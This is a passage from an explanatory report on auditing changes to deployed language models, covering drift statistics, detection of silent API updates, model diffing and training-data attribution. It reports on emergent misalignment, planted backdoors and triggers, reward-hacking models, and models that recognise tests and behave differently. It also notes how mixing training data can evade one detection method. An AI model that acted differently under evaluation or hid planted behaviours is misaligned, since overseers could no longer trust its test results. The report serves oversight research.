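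0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

The second and third updates measure 0.026 and 0.022 nats.

Logging every update to a model that learns continuously would produce an enormous record. In Nagaraj's scheme, the software adds up the steps since the last entry and writes a new one only when the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the bank would get an entry after the second update. The entry holds the date, the total and the latest link in the hash chain, so an investigator can match the change in behaviour to a particular set of weights.

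A second running sum decides when to call in a person. It is called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", and factories have long used it to notice when a machine starts to go out of adjustment. Its formula is

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + d_t − k)

Here d_t is the latest step and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With k = 0.01 and a limit of 0.05, the alarm sounds at the third update.

| Update | Chance of refusing | Step (nats) | Running sum C |
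|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.022 | 0.054 |

If the model then stopped changing, the sum would fall by 0.01 at each update and reach zero after six. The sum therefore builds up over a run of changes but returns to zero after an isolated one.

Nagaraj suggests two limits. Crossing the lower one would trigger a day of extra testing, and crossing the higher one would require a person to approve the update before it goes ahead. The company sets a limit according to how many false alarms it can accept, for example one every 250 business days. Statisticians have proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay in detecting a change. The proof assumes a more exact input than the raw divergence, so Nagaraj claims only that this version comes close to that minimum delay.

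### What the running sums miss

The three steps in the example add up to 0.084 nats, but comparing the first version directly with the last gives 0.226. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so one large change gives a higher figure than several small ones that add up to it. The total can also be too high. If the chance of refusing fell from 0.9 to 0.8 and then returned to 0.9, the two steps would add up to 0.081 even though the model ended where it began. Because the total counts every change along the way, finding the net change requires comparing the first and last versions directly.

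Slow change can fail to trigger the alarm. Suppose the chance of refusing falls from 0.9 to 0.6 over thirty updates, by 0.01 each time. Each version differs from the one before by less than 0.001 nats, far below the allowance of 0.01, so the CUSUM stays at zero. The thirty steps add up to only 0.009, which is below the logging rule's threshold of 0.05, so the rule does not trigger an entry either. A variant of Nagaraj's rule compares each version with the last one logged, and with the same threshold it would trigger an entry at the thirteenth update. A company should probably also compare every new version with the approved original, which takes almost no extra work once the answers are on file.

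The divergence also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. A rise in the chance of refusing from 0.6 to 0.9 measures 0.311 nats, more than the fall did, although the bank would welcome it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes a simpler statistic, the share of requests on which the type of outcome changes, for instance from refusing to answering. It treats any result above zero as a reason to look at those requests, since the change may be an improvement. This statistic misses changes in the content of an answer, such as when the assistant still recommends mortgages but recommends worse ones, so the bank would also have to score the advice itself.

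### Simulations and a limit on detection

Nagaraj tested the procedure on the same 24-weight classifier used in the hash chain test, with a reference set of 80 inputs. A test on a model this small mostly checks the mathematics. The paper is a single-author preprint.

One simulation compared two changes of equal size to a model's weights, one in the direction that changes the model's error fastest and the other at right angles to it. The first change affected the model's answers about 2.3 times as much as the second. A company that measured only how far the weights had moved would have treated the two changes as equally important.

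In another simulation, a static, a slow-learning and a fast-learning model ran for 500 steps each and produced 0, 29 and 128 log entries respectively. The alarm never sounded in 150 runs of 5,000 steps with ordinary learning. When Nagaraj added a steady drift to the weights, it sounded after seven steps for the weakest drift and immediately for the strongest.

Nagaraj's theorem shows that some changes to the weights will always be too small for such a monitor to detect. In the simulation, a monitor with a detection threshold of 0.001 nats missed all 20 random changes of size 0.01 but detected every one of size 0.05.

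Someone therefore still has to inspect the weights directly from time to time, but the theorem does not set the interval. Nagaraj suggests calculating it by dividing the largest hidden change the validator can tolerate by the fastest rate at which such a change could build up. If the validator tolerates a change of 0.05 and the model could drift by 0.01 a month, the interval is five months. The weak point is the monthly rate, which somebody has to estimate or assume.

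### Telling change from noise

The simulations used exact probabilities. With a real language model, the company has to estimate them from a sample of responses, and two samples from the same model will differ. If the company samples 100 responses from each version to a question that the model either refuses or answers, the measured divergence will average about 0.01 nats even if nothing has changed, which would use up the whole allowance in the example. With 1,000 responses from each version, the average falls to about 0.001 nats.

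This noise is easy to mistake for an update. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a test in which a hosted model ranked sets of items and was sent the same 100 requests a day later. Only 78 of the rankings came back the same. The change was first labelled overnight drift, but the rankings varied just as much when the requests were repeated several times within a day.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures the noise first. Every version answers every question twice, and since nothing changed in between, any difference between the two sets of answers must be noise. In Kaplan's main test the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Kaplan uses this to calculate the smallest change that the test would detect four times out of five. With 30 questions in six wordings each, that minimum ranged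 from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. Most of the noise came from the models and very little from the AI system that scored the answers, so adding questions would help more than improving the scorer.

Rare misconduct is much harder to track. Telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version, and answers to rewordings of the same question don't count as independent. A routine test could easily miss a doubling in the rate of an unlawful act from one in 250 answers to about one in 120.

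### Updates that nobody announced

A bank that uses another company's model over the internet sends its requests to an address called an endpoint and cannot see the model's weights. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a very cheap way to detect changes to such a model. They send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over a batch of requests and compare the averages with those from a later batch. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they mix the two batches, split them at random many times, and count how often a gap that large appears.

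On test models, this method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though changes confined to a small set of added weights were harder to detect. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of which has been confirmed. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which customers might have expected to be more stable. When the researchers asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it needs probabilities that only 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace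 returned.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that works from the text alone. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the weights can then make the endpoint favour one of them. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints. As an example of what customers can miss, they cite faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to one model and went undetected for weeks.

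Both methods show the bank when to run its full reference set, but a change they detect may have no effect on how the assistant treats customers.

Other studies have found changes in conduct. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, under the same model name. In August, the SpiralBench test project found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in long conversations. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The older ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a difference in testing is less likely to explain the result.

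Even a dated version name doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that one experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026. It attributes this to a silent update, but that is an inference from eight runs in each month. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a provider can change the filters and routing software around a model without changing its weights. In its tests of a hosted model, one component of bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

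Announced releases vary as well. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. From one generation to the next, the prompts succeeded more often against GPT and Claude models and less often against Pixtral and Qwen models. The GPT increase came from prompts that included images. Success with text alone fell slightly, so a company that tested only text would have recorded an improvement. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), however, found that refusal habits differ more between model families than between generations of one family. In a test about hateful content, Llama models wrongly refused 6.6% of harmless requests in one generation and 8.6% in a later one. A model's family may therefore give the bank a rough idea of how cautious the next version will be, but not of how that version will handle a false statement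 of income.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Research on "emergent misalignment" suggests that the reference set for a mortgage assistant should include questions on subjects other than mortgages. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then also gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational.

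The size of the effect varies widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 27.7% after a narrow fine-tune. But Kaplan cites a study of nine open models in which the rate was only 0.68% after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% without it. The rate depends on the model, the training data and the test questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment was uneven across questions, so a set of eight or ten could miss most of it or greatly exaggerate it.

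Kaplan's experiment shows how easily a test can miss a change in behaviour. He fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked it questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether it would accept more resources or access than its task needed. The table gives the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

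| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons before answering | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice looked almost the same as one trained on none when reasoning was on, but it gave acceptable answers far less often when reasoning was off. The pattern was the same for medical advice, where 2% of new questions got harmful answers with reasoning on and 42% with it off. About 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off early, were enough to hide most of the change.

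Reasoning probably brings back the behaviour the model's developers originally trained, rather than helping the model conceal a plan, because Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer in under 2% of replies. But operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. If the bank tested its assistant with reasoning on and then turned it off for customers, its development history would contain accurate test results for a setting that customers never used. The bank should test with reasoning on and off, and the history should record the setting.

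Harmless training data can also change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points in a small Llama model and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off. For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recommends comparing a fine-tuned model both with its starting point and with a copy fine-tuned on matched harmless data. The first comparison shows what changed for customers. The second helps show whether the content of the training data caused the change, which matters when deciding whether the person who chose the data is to blame.

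Kaplan's paper is another single-author preprint, on two small models that he deliberately contaminated. Nobody has shown how wide the range of hidden changes is in a leading commercial model. It is also unclear why the effects of narrow training spread so far, and researchers are looking inside the models to find out.

### Choosing the questions and keeping them out of training

A large change can go unnoticed if it affects only inputs missing from the reference set. Nagaraj recommends covering the main kinds of real input and adding extra examples where a decision has serious consequences. Larger sets cost more to run after each update. For the Etzionis' lending program, the most useful items would be pairs of applicants who differ only in zip code or school. For a pricing agent, each item would have to be a whole simulated market, since one price in one round reveals very little.

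The form of the test matters as much as its subject. Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more generally. Safety training with chat-style prompts then made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A company that deploys an agent but tests it only with chat questions could miss this kind of misbehaviour.

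It also helps to report each kind of conduct separately. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven kinds, the overall score did not change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

Once a company has chosen good questions, it has to keep them out of the training data. A model trained on the reference set can learn the right answers to those questions and behave no better elsewhere. The bank could train on the set by accident, for example if it stored its test runs with ordinary customer conversations and later trained on the whole collection. In Nagaraj's basic scheme the company and the validator both hold the set, which makes such accidents more likely. Nagaraj therefore also wants the validator to keep some questions secret, and suggests replacing them regularly.

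*RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set of questions and a fresh set. A company needs saved checkpoints to see how earlier versions answer the fresh questions. If the latest version beats its predecessor on the permanent set but not on fresh questions of the same kind, its developers have probably trained it on the permanent set.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a secret, well-chosen set of prompts can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Models' ability to tell tests from real use is now well established. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave models transcripts of both and had them estimate which were tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models also scored well above chance.

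Models that recognise a test often don't say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two successive Anthropic models. When the institute asked after a task whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who only searched transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

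Measurements inside the model support this. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment test of the later Claude Opus 4.7, the model said in about 9% of transcripts that it might be under evaluation. These figures cover models released by May 2026, and newer ones may well recognise tests more often.

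Models sometimes, but not always, behave differently when they recognise a test. In one study, adding or removing remarks in a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. But Kaplan cites another study in which such remarks had little effect. In his own experiment, AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, and the most test-like ones showed no less drift than the others. At least one outside evaluator has nevertheless declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

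The main danger for a development history is that a model's ability to spot tests changes between versions. Kaplan argues that a flaw in the scoring does little harm if it affects both versions equally, because it cancels out in the comparison. This doesn't hold if the newer version is better at spotting tests. A fall in measured bad behaviour could mean that the model has improved, or only that it recognises tests more often. *The Evaluation Differential* raises this doubt about work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made the models more aware of their situation.

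A company can reduce the problem by building part of its reference set from real requests, with personal details removed, and by recording how often each version identifies the items as tests. If that rate jumps and misconduct falls in the same update, the company should check the new version's behaviour in actual use before recording the fall as an improvement.

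## Reading changes inside the model

A model that recognises a test may answer differently, so a company that tests its model only by asking questions can be misled. Someone who has the weights of two versions can also compare what happens inside them while they process the same text. This comparison, called model diffing, can reveal what an update taught the model even if nobody thought to ask about it. It is a branch of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

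Most of the evidence comes from small open models in which researchers had planted something for the methods to find. The methods also require the model's weights, so the bank that uses another company's model over the internet can't apply them. The supplier could, and so could an auditor with access to the supplier's files.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model processes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer passes the next a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. A single number usually reveals little, but many concepts correspond to a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list. For example, when the pattern for refusing is strong, the model tends to refuse. Researchers can check this by adding the pattern to the activations or subtracting it while the model writes, which is called steering, and seeing whether the model refuses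 more or less often.

Researchers also have a way to find directions they did not think to look for. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder on a language model with a single layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation h as a sum:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + ε

Each d, usually called a feature, is a direction in a large dictionary, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Almost all the strengths are zero, so a few features account for most of the activation. The last term, ε, is the part of the activation that the features don't account for. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest, often with help from an AI system.

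### One dictionary for two versions

Separate dictionaries for the April and June versions of a model would be hard to compare, because entry 500 in one may not match entry 500 in the other. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic proposed two solutions. The first, stage-wise model diffing, is to train a dictionary on the original model, continue training it on the fine-tuned model, and track which entries change. The second, a crosscoder, is a single dictionary trained on both versions at once.

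In a crosscoder, each feature has a single strength but two directions, one for each version. If only the June version uses a feature, the April direction serves no purpose and shrinks towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_new‖ − ‖d_old‖) / max(‖d_new‖, ‖d_old‖))

A feature with length 2.0 in June and 0.1 in April scores 0.975. Scores above 0.9 mark a feature as new, scores below 0.1 mark it as lost, and scores around 0.5 mean that both versions use it about equally.

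Many of the features that the original design marked as new were false positives. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated Anthropic's experiment on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The crosscoder marked 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, but most of them were also present in the pretrained version.

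One cause was a penalty on long directions, which could push the older version's direction to zero even though that version used the concept a little. In other cases, the crosscoder represented the concept in the older version with a different combination of entries. Either error could mislead an investigator. If the April mortgage assistant already had a weak tendency to help customers overstate their income, the list could show that tendency as new in June, and the investigator would blame the person who ordered the June training.

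Minder and colleagues check for this by finding the amount of a supposedly new feature that best fits the older version's activations and dividing it by the amount that best fits the newer version's. A ratio near zero supports the finding that the feature is new, and a ratio near one means the older version already had it. They also replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of the features this design marked as new passed the check.

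The surviving features were fairly easy to interpret. One responded when a user stated something false. Another responded strongly to "When were you scared?", addressed to the model, and much more weakly to "When are people scared?"

Minder and colleagues tested how much of the change the features explained by adding them to the older version's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat version. The full dictionary closed 78% of the gap between the two versions' predictions near the start of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers, where the leftover term ε closed slightly more. A list of new features could therefore miss at least as much of the change as it includes.

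A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that the model has just learned from an old one that it now uses in different circumstances. For example, it couldn't show whether the bank's assistant had just learned to flatter customers or already knew how and had started doing it about mortgages. A careful entry would describe the feature as "active in June and not in April" and leave out the word "learned".

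### Small changes that a crosscoder misses

Chat training changes much of a model at once, but a short fine-tune may be enough to build in one unlawful habit. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* why ordinary crosscoders tend to miss such a small change. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features at a time, and it is trained to reproduce the activations of both model versions accurately. Representing a rare, slight change adds almost nothing to that accuracy, so the crosscoder uses common features instead.

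Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that the two versions don't share. They add a term to the training error to measure how well those features predict the difference between the versions' activations. To make the difference easier to detect, they have each version answer 100,000 general prompts and run both versions on all the answers.

They tested this on ten models with between 1 and 9 billion weights, each with a planted change such as a false belief, a secret word or a habit of giving bad advice. Steering each model with the three features that had the strongest tilt towards its fine-tuned version reliably brought out or suppressed the planted behaviour, which the existing crosscoders had failed to do. By default, the dictionary's training text included the data used to plant the behaviour, which an investigator may not have. They report similar results without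 that data.

The method takes little computation. It runs about 200 million tokens through each model, and each token takes roughly two calculations per weight. Two models of 9 billion weights would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or ten hours on a graphics processor that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ per second. Training the dictionary adds to this, but even for a model a hundred times larger, the total would be small compared with training the model itself.

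### Traces of narrow training

An even simpler method finds much the same thing without a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and ran the first five tokens of each through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the old middle-layer activations from the new ones and averaged the results. The average was quite readable even though the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning had affected more than the subject it was about.

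The researchers read the average difference by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model output the word closest to it, and by using it to steer the fine-tuned model while it answered unrelated questions. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, so reading its training data would not have revealed the preference. The words that came out included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

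Tests of the method covered 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. An AI agent received the words and the steered answers, could ask both versions a few questions, and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another AI system, which knew the correct answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required only the broad subject, while a 4 required specific details.

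| What the agent had | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The method still worked when the team compared the fine-tuned model with its original pretrained version, skipping the chat version in between. So an investigator who lacks the checkpoint from just before the suspicious update may be able to use a much older one.

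But the traces depend on the training being narrow. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. When the team mixed the planted material with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Even one part web text to ten parts planted material weakened the traces considerably. In some models, the mixing also made the planted facts less well learned, so hiding a change this way may weaken the change itself. Still, an owner who knows about the method can easily defeat it by mixing in ordinary text, and an honest company that mixes its data for good reasons will do the same by accident.

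### From two checkpoints to an entry

One of the *Narrow Finetuning* models shows how such a comparison could become an entry in a development history. The model is Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which also made it behave badly on other subjects. Suppose the versions before and after fine-tuning were the bank's checkpoints of 4 May and 11 May, and nobody had recorded the data used in between.

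The words closest to the difference included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the later version and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began, "Triple the risk to make returns?" The agent concluded that the fine-tuning had promoted speculative investing and that the model now recommended extreme risks on other subjects too. The agent received the top grade.

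An entry based on this could read:

> We compared the 11 May model with the 4 May model by averaging the difference in their activations at the middle layer over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. The difference resembles writing about high-risk investment, and strengthening it brings such advice into unrelated answers. The update probably included narrow training on investment material. Our confidence in this is about two in three, assuming that one update in ten includes undeclared narrow training and that the method raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. We have not yet tested other layers or the effect on customers.

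The confidence is lower than 91% because that figure is the success rate on models that all had something planted. If ten of 100 updates had undeclared training, the method would produce about nine correct findings. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it would also produce four or five false alarms among the other 90, so about two findings in three would be correct. The 5% is a guess, but the bank could measure the real rate by running the method on updates whose data it knows.

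This was also a favourable example, since the agent reliably recognised the problem from the activation results alone in only three of the six models with planted bad advice.

### Describing a change in words

The agent had to infer the purpose of the training from scattered words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead trained the changed model to describe its own change. They made 4,760 variants of a model, each with a small change to its weights that gave it a favourite topic. The topic appeared only when a message began with a secret code. When given its code, one variant explained language models by comparing them to basketball stars.

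They then used 4,660 of the variants to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that anyone can attach to the model. With the adapter attached, the model had to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" For two models with 4 billion weights, answers on the 100 held-back variants scored about 4.8 out of 5 with the adapter and about 1.2 without it. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, which was not in its training data.

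The adapter failed on a different kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories, and it scored between 4.2 and 4.6. When they swapped the two adapters, using each on the kind of change the other was trained for, the scores fell to between 1.1 and 1.3. The swapped adapters still produced an answer each time, so an investigator who didn't know what kind of change to expect could get a fluent but wrong description.

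No adapter could find the secret codes. Even one that Goel and colleagues trained for that purpose got none of the 100 test codes right in any of the five models they tried. They suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be inherently harder than identifying the behaviour. For Volkswagen's software, this would be like discovering that the car can switch off its emission controls, but not when it does so. The method is also demanding to set up, since it requires thousands of fine-tuned variants of the model under examination.

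*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way of putting activations into words. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much each activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that this identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the small part of brain activity that a person can describe and use deliberately.

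The lens could help detect models that recognise a test without mentioning it. A company could run it on two versions of a model with the same reference set and see whether the idea of being tested had become stronger in the newer one. But on this account, most of the model's processing stays outside that group of concepts. A habit of rejecting applicants from certain neighbourhoods could be part of that processing, so its absence from the lens's results would not show that the lending program is free of it.

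### Finding the date of a change

Comparing two versions shows that something changed between them, and a series of checkpoints can narrow down when. One way is to choose a trait in advance and measure it in every checkpoint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, outlines a tool for this called a persona vector, which Chen and colleagues developed with Anthropic. It starts from a plain description of a trait, such as flattery. The model produces answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and the researchers subtract one group's average activation from the other's:

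v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without it)

The bank could make such a vector for "steers customers towards a mortgage application". At each checkpoint, it would run the same customer questions through the model and measure how far the average activation lies in the direction of v. If the results for five weekly checkpoints were 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.2, the bank would look for the cause in the fourth week's training.

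The bank could also score training data before using it. For each example, it would measure how far the answer lies in the direction of v and subtract the score of the model's own answer to the same question. Examples with a large positive difference would probably strengthen the trait, so someone could read those first. A log of these scores would also show what the bank knew before it trained the model.

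A persona vector tracks only a trait that somebody thought to describe, and it can also pick up unintended traits. If the answers that push mortgages are all longer than the others, part of v will represent length, and the measure will rise whenever the model's answers get longer. Steering the model with v and reading its answers is a reasonable way to check for this.

To date when an ability appeared, researchers can repeat a test on each checkpoint, as *What do Language Models Learn and When?* did. The date can only be as precise as the checkpoint spacing allows. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints over a 56-day run would place a change within about three days, and daily ones within a day. If a trait stays once it has appeared, an investigator can find the right day among 56 in at most six tests by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining period. Traits can also come and go during training,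 and then the investigator has to test every checkpoint.

### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

Once an investigator knows the week in which a behaviour appeared, the next task is to find the examples responsible. Training-data attribution estimates this from the same formula that describes a training step. Let q be the unlawful answer under investigation, and let L(q) be the model's error on it, which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. If training takes one small step on an example z, then

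change in L(q) ≈ −η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. In a model with two weights, let ∇L(q) be (0.5, −0.2) and the learning rate η be 0.1. An example with gradient (0.4, 0.1) gives a product of 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, so training on it lowers the error by 0.018 and makes the unlawful answer more likely. An example with gradient (−0.1, 0.3) gives −0.05 − 0.06 = −0.11, so training on it makes the answer less likely.

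A method called TracIn adds up these estimates over the saved checkpoints to give each training example a total score. This is another reason to keep the checkpoints and the lists of batches. Calculating a gradient for one example takes about as much computation as training on it, so scoring every example at twenty checkpoints takes about as much as twenty passes through the data. That is practical for a fine-tune on a few thousand conversations but not for the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, where researchers have to use rougher approximations or score only some of the examples.

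The result is still an estimate. The method treats each example separately, but a hundred similar examples may have produced the behaviour together, so that removing any one of them would change nothing. The only direct test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain from an earlier checkpoint, and see whether the behaviour returns.

Attribution can also only score examples that are in the record. Morris and colleagues found that training on documents from outside a model's training set could produce a model that performed similarly. If the bank left the real cause out of its log, attribution would give the highest score to whichever recorded example came closest, which might implicate the wrong employee.

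### The dispute over how readable networks are

Researchers began building dictionaries because they had concluded that they could not read the network's own units, called neurons. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

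In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to propose that explanation, argued that it was mostly wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that he labels a working hypothesis, he claims that most neurons in modern models have one main function and that people can understand them directly. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell.

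He blames much of the apparent mixing on neurons that pick up related meanings as they develop. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B covered "poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron. He estimates that nearly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

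Some readers compared the 90% with a 2023 project at OpenAI in which Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that this is not a like-for-like comparison. A better one uses the same model, and Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL. Chance could shift that figure by about four points either way, so the improvement is real by his own standard. But Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely.

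Later work supports parts of the claim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, calls neurons sparse, predictable, and easy to describe briefly. In one experiment, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the tested parts of a model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

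The results are less encouraging for large models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons someone would have to account for to explain a single token rose about twentyfold.

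Nanda's other objection matters more for a development history. He doubts that researchers who understand part of what each neuron does can guarantee that their understanding is complete, because a neuron that is harmless on its own could contribute to something harmful in combination with others. In GPT-2 XL, the 30% of neurons without one main meaning would number about 92,000, so many such combinations are possible.

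Studying neurons directly could still make versions easier to compare. Fine-tuning normally leaves a model's neurons in place, so a researcher can compare each neuron before and after without training a dictionary. This avoids the crosscoder's false "new" features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with models that had planted triggers, broad misconduct from narrow training, or preferences learned from unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Their work also suggests that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which is another reason for caution before recording a behaviour as newly learned.

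### What a comparison leaves open

None of these methods can prove that nothing else changed. Most of them examine one layer and report the strongest differences, so they could easily miss a weak change when there is also a strong one. A company can prove that two versions are the same only by showing that their weights are identical, which it can do by comparing hashes. If the hashes differ, an entry should list the layers, texts and traits that someone examined, and make no claim about the rest.

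A feature's label is also a hypothesis. If Cammarata is right about the pointed shapes, experts misread one of the best-known neurons in the field for years. In another example, from Shone and Dunlap, a neuron in a Llama model helps to produce the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel, but an automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention John. Good average scores for a whole dictionary don't show that its labels are correct either, because they often fail to distinguish features that a model learned from patterns that would appear in a network with random weights.

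Steering provides better evidence for a label, since strengthening a feature labelled "pushes mortgages" should make the assistant push mortgages. But a positive result shows only that the feature can cause the behaviour. To find out whether it did for a particular customer, an investigator would have to run the saved checkpoint on that customer's conversation, remove the feature, and see whether the recommendation changed.

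Claims that a developer has removed knowledge or an ability from a model deserve the same caution. Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous hacking knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights. A developer who records that a model no longer has a dangerous ability may therefore know only that the model no longer shows it in tests.

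## Using AI monitors to write the record

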